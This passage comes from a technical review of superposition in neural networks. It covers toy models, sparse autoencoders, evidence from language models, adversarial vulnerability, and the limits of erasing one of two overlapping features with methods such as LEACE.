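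At intermediate levels of sparsity, many neurons had one feature with a large weight and several with small weights. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations come from its main feature, so it looks monosemantic if you check only those. Researchers have seen the same pattern in language models. Deleting a neuron because its strongest activations all concern the unwanted concept may also damage the features with smaller weights.

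One of these networks used an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues call asymmetric superposition. A neuron reads two features with weights 2 and -1/2, and writes to their outputs with weights 1/2 and 2:

h = ReLU(2x_1 - x_2/2)

When x_2 = -1 and x_1 = 0, h is 0.5. The second output correctly receives 1, and the first receives only 0.25 when it should be 0. When x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 0, h is 2. The first output correctly receives 1, but the second receives 4 when it should be 0. Nearly all the interference now runs from x_1 to the second output. Another neuron removes it by turning on when x_1 is positive and pushing the second output below zero, so that the final ReLU sets it to zero.

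Deleting the inhibiting neuron could therefore do harm that can't be seen from its own activations. Without it, the network would output a large value for the second feature whenever the first was present. Someone trying to remove the first feature might reasonably target this neuron, because it responds to that feature.

### Why computing takes more neurons than storing

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, worked out how many neurons a network needs to compute new features. In their main task, the network receives n pairs of inputs and has to compute the logical AND of each pair, an output that is on only when both inputs are on. If only a few features are active at a time, a layer can store n of them in a number of dimensions of order log n, but computing n ANDs takes at least order √(n log n) neurons. Going from a million features to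 a trillion doubles the number of dimensions needed for storage and multiplies the minimum number of neurons needed for computation by about 1,400.

The weights have to specify which output belongs to which pair. The n outputs can come in n! orders, so specifying one takes about n log n bits. A layer of m neurons that reads from m others has m² weights. With a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, m² must therefore be at least of order n log n. This bound holds even if the network errs on a fixed fraction of the relevant inputs, as long as that fraction is below one half. Adler and Shavit also designed a network that needs only order √n log n neurons and makes no errors when at most two inputs are on. One of its mechanisms later appeared in small networks trained on logical clauses.

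Shi and colleagues stress that the bound applies to a network design that must be able to compute any such list when its weights are changed. A single, regular task can need fewer neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer that computes the AND of every pair among n inputs, which gives about n²/2 outputs. For an arbitrary list of that length, Adler and Shavit's bound would require at least order n neurons. Leaving out logarithmic factors, this layer needs only order n^(2/3), even if the inputs are themselves in superposition.

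In the simplest version, each neuron is connected to a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of -1, so it turns on only if at least two of those inputs are on. The readout tests whether inputs A and B are both on by averaging the neurons connected to both. Some of these neurons also turn on when A is off, because B and another of their inputs are on, but this has little effect on the average when few inputs are on. For deeper networks, Hänni and colleagues add layers that correct errors before they build up.

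They also proved that suitable random layers already make the AND of every pair of features readable, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√m. A probe may therefore find "A and B" even if the layer never learned to compute it and the network never uses it.

*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how wide a layer must be to store the inputs to the ANDs, which is a separate question from how many neurons compute them. Each AND gets its own readout neuron. The n features have random directions, and k of them are active. The readout for a pair measures the activations along the sum of the two directions, which gives about 0, 1 or 2 depending on how many of the pair are active. With the threshold at 1.5, and k small enough that log k is negligible beside log n, the expected number of errors vanishes once the width exceeds about 16k log n. Moving the threshold towards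 2 reduces this to about 4k log n, because pairs with exactly one active feature far outnumber pairs with two.

Half of each width is enough if the aim is to get all the outputs right with high probability. The two aims need different widths because the readouts share features. One unlucky reading of a feature affects every pair that includes it, so errors come in large batches on a few inputs, and these batches raise the average error.

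Recalling facts may involve computation of this kind. To recall that Michael Jordan played basketball, a model has to combine "Michael" with "Jordan", because each name also belongs to other people. *computation in superposition two handcrafted models* describes a network trained to recognise valid pairs of first and last names. It partly used the same mechanism as a version designed by hand.

### A dispute over 100 functions and 50 neurons

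Training may not find a solution that works on paper. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to output x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 sparse features. An easy solution is to use one neuron for each of 50 features and ignore the other 50 features. When active values are spread evenly between -1 and 1, leaving out ReLU(x) gives an average squared error of 1/6 for an ignored feature, so the easy solution has an average error of 0.0833 per active feature. The trained network had a lower error and seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" and left its relation to computation in superposition for later work.

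Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The network first turned the 100 features into fixed random directions in 1,000 dimensions. A bypass around the neurons then supplied the "x" part of the answer. Because random directions are not exactly at right angles, the bypass delivered x - Mx, where M is a table of small overlaps between the features. The neurons therefore had to produce

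ReLU(x) + Mx

and could lower the loss by working on the second term, which needs no nonlinear computation.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat the easy solution on sparse inputs. A network trained with M returned to the easy solution's loss as soon as they continued training it without M. With random tables, the loss fell as the entries grew to a typical size of about 0.03, then rose as they grew further. The neurons read and wrote mostly along the 50 strongest directions of M.

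This is good evidence that the original advantage came from M, but it doesn't fully explain the network. Weights built by hand from M also beat 0.0833 but didn't match the trained network. The 0.0833 figure is calculated for M = 0, and Bhagat and colleagues didn't work out how the best simple solution changes when M is present. Shi and colleagues add that the curves come from single training runs.

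In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (July 2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim got a different result by changing the loss. (Heimersheim is an author of all three papers.) They removed the bypass, so that the target was exactly ReLU(x), and set p to 0.02. The network learned only 50 of the 100 functions with the usual squared error, but it learned all 100 about equally well with the fourth power of the error.

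Suppose a network can make either an error of 1 on one feature and none on another, or an error of 0.75 on both. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 1.13 in the second, so ignoring one feature is better. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.63, so sharing is better. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried five powers above 2, from 2.5 to 8, and all of them led to sharing.

They could also explain most of what the trained network does. Each feature turns on a set of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features, similar to the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues. To test whether the set identifies the feature, they moved the activation values produced by one feature to the neurons of another. In every pair they tested, the strongest output was then the second feature. A simplified copy of the network, described by its sets of neurons and three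 numbers, had a loss only 1.13 times as high as the original. Computing half the functions and ignoring the rest had a loss 28 times as high. Sharing neurons makes the outputs systematically too small, with an average slope of about 0.81 instead of 1.

This agrees with the results from Borobia and colleagues' small networks, described earlier. In those networks, even the best linear readout had 19 to 32 times the minimum possible interference under squared error, but almost exactly the minimum under fourth-power error.

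Squared error can lead to shared computation, as it did in the absolute-value network. That network had biases and a final ReLU that could remove small false signals, while the 50-neuron network had neither, which may explain why their results differed. Language models usually train on a different loss, based on the probability they assign to the next word, so neither result directly shows what happens in them.

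### Shared weights

When the features in two layers overlap, the connections between them overlap too. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) illustrates this with the original toy model. Multiplying W^T by W gives a table U, whose entry U_ij is the effective connection from feature j to the output for feature i. A network that only copies its input should connect each feature only to itself. The entries that connect different features are interference weights, which exist only because the feature directions overlap. They cause the false readings in the pentagon, for example.

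In the first example, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, U has 10,000 entries but W has only 2,000, so the entries of U can't all vary independently. Changing one number in W can change up to 199 effective connections, which means an edit meant to cut one connection will usually alter others.

It would help to know which connections matter. When Olah and colleagues trained two copies of this network from different starting points, the real connections were clearly positive in both, while the false connections created by interference were unrelated between the two copies. In a harder example with 128 features and 16 dimensions, real and false connections overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would also have removed real ones. Deleting connections one at a time and measuring the loss would separate them better, but ten million features would have 100 trillion connections to test.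 Olah and colleagues describe the note as very preliminary and ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

Even a real connection may serve two features at once. In another of their examples, a network has to double two features after squeezing them into one dimension as an antipodal pair:

h = x_1 - x_2

Multiplying h by 2 doubles both features, so the network needs only one weight. Setting that weight to zero to remove the first feature would also erase the second. The weight cannot be split into a part for each feature, because each feature uses the whole weight.

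Braun and colleagues found a milder version of this when they tried to divide the weights of their 50-neuron network into separate components, one for each function. Switching off components that belonged to inactive features usually had little effect. But some components also helped compute a second feature's function, and switching them off while that feature was active could raise the error sharply.

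## Do trained language models store concepts in this way?

Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so researchers have to estimate the features before measuring how much they overlap. Researchers can easily mistake an error in the estimate for a property of the model.

### Sparse autoencoders

The most common way to estimate features is to train a sparse autoencoder on a model's activations. The method assumes that the activations h on any input are a sum of a few directions from a very long list. An encoder computes one number for each of the F directions on the list:

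z_j = ReLU(e_j · h + b_j)

A decoder then rebuilds the activations from these numbers:

h' = c + z_1 d_1 + ... + z_F d_F

The list of directions d_j is the dictionary, and each z_j is a latent. Training adjusts the dictionary, the encoder and the constants to minimise the average of

|h - h'|² + λ (z_1 |d_1| + ... + z_F |d_F|)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises active latents, so training favours dictionaries that describe each input with only a few latents. If the superposition hypothesis is right and training succeeds, each latent should match one feature of the model.

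Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of these autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The autoencoders had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on average per token (a word or part of a word), and these explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many latents had recognisable meanings. One responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures as well as in text, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Others respond to sarcasm or to errors in code. Turning latents up or down changed the model's output in ways that fitted their apparent meanings.

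In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents were dead, meaning inactive over a sample of ten million tokens. The remaining 12 million or so far outnumber the dimensions in any language model's layer. This count alone is not evidence of superposition, because the experimenter chooses the dictionary's size, F, and directions that outnumber the dimensions always overlap. Better evidence is that many latents make sense and affect the model's output. Even so, Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a rigorous way to check whether the latents capture what the model computes.

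Comparisons between models give some indirect support. If two networks store the same features along different overlapping directions, their raw activations can look dissimilar. Liu, Issa and colleagues found that the autoencoder latents of pretrained vision and language models resembled each other more than the raw activations did, as superposition predicts. This result also depends on how well the autoencoders recovered the features.

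### Loss and width

The output layer of a language model has a known list of directions, one for each token. The model scores each possible next token by measuring the activations along that token's direction. With more than fifty thousand tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, these directions have to overlap. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) used them to test whether superposition explains why wider models have lower losses.

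They started with the usual ReLU toy model and gave it 10,240 features of varying frequency. By changing the penalty on large weights, they could make the network store only the most frequent features or nearly all of them. When it stored few features, the loss was roughly proportional to the total frequency of those it dropped, so how quickly the loss fell as the width increased depended on the distribution of frequencies. When it stored nearly all of them, the loss was roughly proportional to 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions.

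The 1/m comes from how much random directions overlap in m dimensions. The squared coordinates of a direction of length 1 add up to 1, so they average 1/m. The overlap between two random directions behaves like one such coordinate, so its square also averages 1/m. Doubling the width therefore halves the squared interference, and the loss with it. This rule fails if feature frequencies fall steeply enough. For example, when the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the loss falls roughly as 1/m².

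Liu, Liu and Gore then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between token directions fell roughly as 1/m. The toy model predicts that loss also falls as 1/m, apart from a constant. When they fitted the models' losses with a constant plus a term proportional to 1/m^k, they found k = 0.91 ± 0.04, and published results for the Chinchilla models gave k = 0.88 ± 0.06.

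The result about overlaps is weak evidence, since random directions would show the same trend. The fit to the loss is more interesting, but it has other possible explanations. Liu, Liu and Gore cite a theory that predicts the same 1/m scaling of the loss without superposition, because a wider network performs the same task many times over with independent errors, which partly cancel. They consider this theory less relevant to language models, which have far more to represent than they have dimensions. Wider models also tend to have more layers, so to explain the measured exponent, Liu, Liu and Gore must assume that the part of the loss due to depth falls at a similar rate.

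As Shi and colleagues note, this analysis treats tokens as features and doesn't measure the layers before the output. A stronger test would change the amount of interference in a language model while keeping its width fixed, and check whether the loss changed as predicted.

### Signs of error correction

A network that computes with overlapping features has to remove small false signals before they build up over many layers. A small push in an arbitrary direction, which is probably interference, should therefore have little effect, while a push along a feature direction should start to have an effect at a smaller size. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for this pattern in six open language models.

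They took the activations at an early layer, turned them towards a chosen direction without changing their length, and measured how far the activations near the end of the network moved. Small turns had almost no effect. They recorded how large a turn was needed for the effect to cross a threshold, first for two directions separately and then for mixtures of the two.

Suppose the threshold needs a push of size s_1 along the first direction alone, or s_2 along the second alone. If a mixture reaches it with a push of u_1 along the first and u_2 along the second, they fit the exponent q in

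(u_1/s_1)^q + (u_2/s_2)^q = 1

With q = 2, a mixture of directions is as effective as a single direction when each direction is measured in units of its own threshold. If q is larger, the mixture must be larger to have the same effect. The difference is modest at the values they found. For two equally sensitive directions and q = 2.3, an even mixture must be about 5% larger than a push along either direction alone.

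A response with q = 2 can't protect features in superposition, because it can single out at most m directions. For Gemma-2-9B, the median exponents were:

| How the directions were chosen | Median q |
|---|---|
| Average difference between paired sentences, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.30 |
| Most active latents of a sparse autoencoder | 2.19 |
| Search for directions with a large effect on later layers | 2.16 |
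| Average difference between unrelated texts | 2.02 |
| Random | 2.02 |
| Directions of greatest variance | 1.97 |

The result for paired sentences held in all six models. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated these directions towards random ones, the exponent q fell steadily to about 2. In a toy network with known features, q was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions, but 2.3 to 2.6 for directions whose cosine similarity to the true ones was about 0.8. The language models may therefore have low values of q because the estimated directions are only approximately right.

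This is some of the most direct evidence from inside language models, but it doesn't establish superposition. The sentence pairs gave only 33 directions, far fewer than the model's dimensions, and the analysis left out pairs with a cosine of 0.1 or more. A network with a separate dimension for each feature might also treat those directions specially. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim add that the model may resist small pushes because training made it generally robust, or because some mechanism returns activations to the curved region where they normally lie. In preliminary experiments, they also found directions with a high q that didn't otherwise behave like features.

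### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that a person would still classify it correctly, but the network does not. Elhage and colleagues saw a possible link to superposition. In ordinary data, few overlapping features are active together, but an attacker can change many of them slightly, choosing the sign of each change so that the false signals add up. Gorton and Lewis (2025) explain in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that the total can then exceed the negative bias that normally removes small interference.

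Suppose all feature directions have length 1 and the attacker can change the input by a vector of length r. Before the ReLU, the reading for feature i can then change by at most r times the square root of the sum of squared overlaps between W_i and every feature direction, including W_i itself. The minimum total overlap derived earlier implies that this sum averages at least n/m across features. In the pentagon it is 2.5, so the attacker can cause 2.5 times the squared error that would be possible without overlap.

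Elhage and colleagues found a similar pattern in their trained toy models, using changes one tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability to these changes more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Training on attacked inputs reduced superposition, but eliminating it required attacks 80% as long as the inputs.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea in small classifiers, where each class has a known direction. They used these directions to calculate the best attack for turning one class into another. Attacks found by ordinary search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the calculated ones. When correlations in the data forced separately trained networks into nearly the same arrangement, an attack designed for one network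 worked on another 98% of the time, compared with 5% when the data was uncorrelated. When every class had its own dimension, all 1,000 attacks failed.

They then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. An attack that made a truck look like a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". With ten classes in two dimensions, the overlaps between class directions predicted such side effects well, with a correlation of 0.89, but with ten dimensions the correlation was only 0.16. Stronger weight decay also increased the correlation, from 0.14 to 0.79, in classifiers without a narrow layer, where it made the activations vary along fewer directions.

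These results explain the form of the attacks better than they explain why networks are vulnerable. Shi and colleagues report that the image classifiers' resistance to attack was low and roughly the same at every width, so reducing the overlap at the output did not protect them. Features in earlier layers may still have overlapped. Rival explanations are that networks rely on fragile but predictive patterns in the training data, or that small changes add up because networks are nearly linear. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it.

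If superposition were the main cause, training a network to resist attacks should reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this by estimating the number of features in use from a sparse autoencoder. If s_i is latent i's share of the total activation, their estimate is

exp( - sum over i of s_i log s_i )

which equals ten when ten latents have equal shares. In networks with ample capacity for a simple task, adversarial training could increase this number while also making the network more robust. On harder tasks, or in smaller networks, the number fell. This contradicts a simple link between superposition and vulnerability, as long as the autoencoder counts features correctly.

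### How dictionaries go wrong

Sparse autoencoders can fail even when their scores are good. One problem is splitting, where a larger dictionary divides one latent into several narrower ones. This might reveal finer features, but it can also happen when the data has none. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues that used data from two round clusters in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two latents.

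Another problem is absorption, where a latent for a general concept fails to activate because a more specific latent activates instead. Chanin and colleagues found a latent in the language model Gemma-2-2B that activates on words beginning with S but not on the word "short". A separate latent for "short" carried the information about its first letter. Average absorption rates reached about 0.35 across the dictionaries they tested for first letters. Deleting the S latent to remove the concept would therefore miss some of its occurrences.

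The sparsity penalty can cause this by itself. Suppose two perpendicular directions of length 1, w_1 and w_2, represent "begins with S" and "is the word short". A dictionary with exactly these directions needs both latents for the word "short", at a penalty of 2 (leaving out the factor λ). A dictionary with the directions w_1 and w_1 + w_2 needs only the second latent, at a penalty of √2, about 1.41. Both dictionaries can reconstruct every input exactly, so training favors the one whose S latent does not activate on "short".

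The size of the dictionary also affects what its latents mean. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a dictionary for GPT-2. It had only 2,304 latents and used about four for each direction, but it explained 55% of the variance among the directions. Many entries in the first dictionary therefore look like combinations of more basic ones. Enlarging a dictionary may not eventually explain everything, either. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve that levels off at about 19% of the variance unexplained as the number of latents grows.

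In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how many true features these methods recover. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. When the features differed widely in frequency, as they probably do in language models, three of four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of them, mainly the most common, while explaining 71% of the variance. The fourth type, which always keeps a fixed number of latents active, recovered 43%.

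Korznikov and colleagues then tested dictionaries for real language models that had to stay close to random directions. Their scores were almost as good as those of ordinary dictionaries:

| Test | Ordinary dictionary | Close to random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions predict when latents are active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a single latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
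| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The "close to random" latents could still move a long way towards real features. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, which allows a cosine of up to 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that start. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. When the directions couldn't move at all, the reconstruction score fell to 0.58, and the score for changing facts was between 0.57 and 0.62. Detecting a concept from one latent still worked about as well in some settings. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests and say explicitly that it is not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

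### Curves and circles

A dictionary entry is a single direction, but some concepts seem to need several dimensions. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the months and the days of the week in circles. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they copied only the circle's plane from one input's activations into another's. This had most of the effect of copying the whole layer, so the plane seems to carry most of the information relevant to the task. But a circle of months can also result from compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features, as it did in the Wikipedia networks.

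Sparse autoencoders tend to cover a curve with many local latents. Bhalla and colleagues tested five types of sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B and found that the autoencoders used many more latents than the curves had dimensions. On the curve representing years, some latents responded to a particular decade and others to the last digit. Each latent had a sensible description, but none described the whole curve.

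Curved features rule out the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which every concept has one direction. They fit a broader version from Modell, in which each concept contributes a point on its own curve or surface and the activations are the sum of these points. In Llama 2-7b, the curve for release dates roughly separates the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, and a similar surface for places separates many US states. The dimensions used by different curves can still overlap. Erasing a whole curve would usually mean erasing several dimensions, which could disturb more of the other features than erasing one direction.

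### The method or the hypothesis?

Shi and colleagues argue that splitting, absorption and unstable dictionaries are failures of the estimating method and do not test superposition. The calculation for "short" supports this, because absorption occurred there even though the two features were at right angles and there was no superposition. A dictionary might therefore fail in the same way whether or not the model's features overlap.

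This defence also weakens the evidence for superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe the evidence that language models use superposition as indirect, and as coming chiefly from the success of sparse autoencoders at finding interpretable directions. If a nearly random dictionary can have equally interpretable latents, interpretability is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own features. Tests that use latents to control a specific computation are more informative, because Makelov and colleagues found that frozen random dictionaries did markedly worse on them.

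Language models probably use superposition. They represent a very large number of things in a few thousand dimensions, their output directions have to overlap, and several effects that superposition predicts have been observed. But the results of every test inside the network have another plausible explanation, and none of these tests has measured how many features share a layer.

### What carries over from the toy models

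The basic geometry of overlapping directions applies to any network. The bounds on reading features back apply only where their assumptions about sparsity and the readout hold. Applying them to a particular layer also requires knowing how many features it has.

Some evidence from outside toy models supports the idea that data determine which features overlap. When Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers from different random starts, the overlaps between classes were very similar from run to run, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99. But the toy models' rules about co-occurrence don't explain this result. Each picture belongs to exactly one class, so the labels "cat" and "dog" never occur together, yet "cat" lay closer to "dog" than to less similar classes, probably because cats and dogs share visual features. In a language model, co-occurrence alone may therefore be a poor guide to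 which concepts an edit will damage.

The exact shapes and thresholds found in toy models may not hold in trained language models, because they depend on simplifications such as independent, equally frequent features. An antipodal pair in a toy model shows how removing one concept could harm another, but not how often that happens in a language model.

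## Can one of two overlapping features be removed without the other?

An antipodal pair is the hardest case because both features lie on the same axis. Samanta and colleagues built small networks containing such a pair, tried to remove one of the two features, and measured what happened to the other.

### A target and its neighbour

Each network compresses 16 features into 4 dimensions. Every feature is active with probability p = 0.1, independently of the others, and an active feature has a value between 0.2 and 1. Feature B is the one to remove, and feature A is its neighbour. Unlike the original toy model, the network learns a separate readout direction V_i for each feature:

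x'_i = ReLU(V_i · h + b_i)

Samanta and colleagues chose the feature directions themselves and kept them fixed. W_A and W_B have the same length, and ρ is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they form an antipodal pair. The other fourteen directions are random. The network first learns to reconstruct its input by adjusting only the readout directions and biases. Samanta and colleagues then add a penalty on B's output to the loss and continue training:

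L = average of [ (1/16) × sum over i of (x_i - x'_i)² + x'_B² ]

The first term still rewards an accurate reading of B, but the penalty has 16 times as much weight, so if B has the value t, the best compromise is an output of t/17.

### What the angle allows

Some limits on removing B follow from geometry alone. Only the angle matters for them, so suppose that both directions have length 1 and that B lies along the first axis:

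W_B = (1, 0)

W_A = (ρ, √(1 - ρ²))

The simplest edit projects out B by setting the first coordinate to zero. This removes B and changes A to (0, √(1 - ρ²)), whose squared length is 1 - ρ².

A slanted map can remove B and keep A whole. It sends the point (h_1, h_2) to

( ρ h_2 / √(1 - ρ²), h_2 )

B's second coordinate is 0, so the map sends B to (0, 0). A's second coordinate is √(1 - ρ²), so the map leaves A unchanged. But the map lengthens some other inputs. For example, it moves (0, 1) to a distance of 1/√(1 - ρ²) from the origin.

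No linear map can do this with less amplification. To see why, let s be the direction (0, 1) and write A's direction as a mixture:

W_A = ρ W_B + √(1 - ρ²) s

Any linear map P acts on the two parts separately. If P sends W_B to zero and leaves W_A as it is, then

W_A = √(1 - ρ²) P s

The left side has length 1, so P s must have length 1/√(1 - ρ²), although s has length 1. The same argument works in more than two dimensions. When ρ is -1, W_A equals -W_B, so every linear map that sends one to zero also sends the other to zero.

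*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) makes the opposite compromise in its method for removing concepts from image generators. The strictest version of the method erases only the part of the target that is perpendicular to the concepts being kept. Removing B this way would leave A untouched, but B would keep a fraction ρ² of its squared length.

| ρ | Angle | Squared length of A left after projecting out B | Amplification needed to remove B and keep A whole | Squared length of B left if the edit avoids A's direction |
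|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 100% | 1 | 0% |
| -0.5 | 120° | 75% | 1.15 | 25% |
| -0.9 | 154° | 19% | 2.29 | 81% |
| -0.99 | 172° | 2% | 7.09 | 98% |
| -1 | 180° | 0% | Impossible | 100% |

Amplification is harmful because other features and noise also have components along s. At ρ = -0.99, the slanted map would turn a disturbance of 0.1 along s into a false A signal of 0.71.

Accepting a partial result helps less than one might hope. Suppose a map may move A by a distance δ, may leave B with length ε, and may lengthen no input more than K times. Samanta and colleagues proved that

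δ + |ρ| ε ≥ 1 - K √(1 - ρ²)

At ρ = -0.99, a map that removes B completely and at most doubles the length of any input must move A by at least 72% of A's length. At ρ = -1, removing B completely moves A by at least its full length for every K, and shrinking B by 70% changes A by at least 70%.

### LEACE

In a trained model, nobody knows W_B in advance. Methods for linear concept erasure use two groups of activations, one with the concept and one without it, to estimate what to remove. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues' *LEACE* (2023) introduced a widely used method called least-squares concept erasure. It uses a formula, so it needs no training.

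LEACE is designed to achieve linear guardedness. This condition means that no predictor using a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant can detect the concept better than one that ignores the activations, under any convex loss (a broad class that includes squared error). It holds exactly when the mean activation is the same with and without the concept, which makes the average of every weighted sum the same too.

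Many edits make the means equal, and LEACE picks the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared change. It has three steps:

1. Subtract the mean activation μ and rescale the activations so that they vary equally in all directions.
2. Find the direction a in which the two groups' means differ, and project it out.
3. Undo the rescaling and add the mean back.

If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and a has length 1, the result is

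h' = h - Σ^(1/2) a ( a · Σ^(-1/2) (h - μ) )

Because of the rescaling, LEACE is usually a slanted map too, but its slant depends on how the activations vary, not on where A lies. In the networks of Samanta and colleagues, the features are independent, so the average activations with and without B differ only along W_B. LEACE therefore removes that direction, which also removes A if A and B are antipodal.

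Activations can still reveal a concept even when their mean is the same with and without it. Suppose an activation is 1 or -1 with equal probability when the concept is present, and 0 when it is absent. Both means are 0, so LEACE would change nothing, but squaring the activation reveals the concept every time. LEACE also guarantees equal means only for the activations used to compute the edit, so the means may differ slightly on new data.

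EleutherAI's *free form leace*, a later post by the method's developers, extends the result from linear maps to edits that can be any function of the activations.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, point out that LEACE doesn't account for the model's main task. Their slanted eraser, SPLICE, gives the same guarantee as LEACE but also preserves the covariance between the activations and a second concept chosen by the user. It fails if the two concepts' directions coincide after the rescaling, which is the same obstacle as at ρ = -1.

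Holstege and colleagues proved that if someone retrains an ordinary linear classifier on the edited activations, without a penalty on large weights, its predictions depend only on which directions the edit removed, not on the slant. The retrained classifier can make up for a shortened A by giving it a larger weight, which amplifies noise just as the slanted map would. SPLICE can still help when the later layers aren't retrained, which is usual in a language model.

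### Measuring detection with AUROC

To compare edits, Samanta and colleagues measured how well a score detects B using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen input with B scores higher than a randomly chosen input without B, counting ties as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a detector that always ranks inputs without B above inputs with B has an AUROC of 0.

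Suppose two inputs with B have scores of 0.6 and 0.2, and three inputs without it have scores of 0.3, 0 and 0. If we pair each input with B with each input without it, the one with B scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Dividing every score by 17 would leave the AUROC at 0.83, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a ReLU turned all five scores into zero, every pair would be a tie and the AUROC would be 0.5.

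AUROC depends only on how inputs are ranked, so LEACE doesn't strictly control it. Suppose an activation is always 0 when the concept is absent. When the concept is present, the activation is 3 a quarter of the time and -1 otherwise. The mean is 0 in both cases, but treating lower activations as stronger evidence of the concept gives an AUROC of 0.75.

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much information about an erased attribute LEACE leaves behind. They erased attributes of faces from the activations of four image models, then trained new detectors to find those attributes. On the data used for the erasure, a linear detector had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. On new pictures, linear detectors reached 0.54 to 0.55 on average, while small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

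### What happens to A

Samanta and colleagues compared several edits on the same 30 networks, all with A and B as an antipodal pair. The errors are average squared errors on ordinary inputs, and the last column includes A:

| Edit | AUROC of B's output | Error for A | Average error for the 15 features other than B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
| Project out W_B | 0.499 | 0.0457 | 0.0276 |
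| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 | 0.0270 |
| Divide B's output by 17 | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
| Train only the readout, with the penalty on B | 0.504 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |

Projecting out W_B and applying LEACE both reduce the detection of B to chance, but they more than double A's error. That error is now higher than the roughly 0.041 it would be if the network always output zero for A. A's own signal is gone, but its readout still picks up interference from other features.

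The networks were not very accurate to begin with, because 16 features share only four dimensions. An error of 0.0203 for A corresponds to an R² of about 0.46, and the AUROC for B starts at 0.853 rather than near 1.

Projecting out W_B raises A's error by about 0.025 and the error of each of the other fourteen features by about 0.003. Those fourteen account for roughly two thirds of the combined increase across these fifteen features. In four dimensions, a random direction has an average squared overlap of 1/4 with W_B, so removing W_B takes about a quarter of the squared length from a typical feature.

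Training only the readout suppresses B's output without degrading A's. Each feature has its own readout direction and bias, so the penalty on B's output doesn't affect A's readout. If the original readout were optimal, the best response to the penalty would be to divide B's output by 17, which would leave the AUROC at 0.853. Most of the trained networks went further than the penalty requires and pushed B's score below zero on nearly every input, so the ReLU set it to zero.

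### The dilemma

These networks show the trade-off introduced at the start. Erasing the shared axis removes A's signal as well as B's, while changing the readout leaves B's contribution to the activations, x_B W_B, unchanged. Someone with access to the network could then recover much of the ability to detect B by restoring its old bias.

The experiment's setup partly determines this outcome. Training the readout can't remove B from the layer because the feature directions are fixed, and it can't harm A because the two features have separate readout weights. Later layers of a language model don't keep the weights for each feature separate, so adjusting how those layers respond to B could also affect A, as in the earlier example of one weight that doubles two features.

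The geometric half of the dilemma applies to linear edits, and a nonlinear edit could avoid it in a simple case. If a layer had only one dimension, with A positive and B negative, replacing the layer's value h with max(0, h) would erase B whenever B was active alone. A ReLU readout for A already discards negative values, so its output would stay the same on every input. In the four-dimensional networks, however, such an edit would also distort the other fourteen features, which lie partly along the same axis. It would also require knowing the axis and which side represents B.

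### When the directions are not opposite

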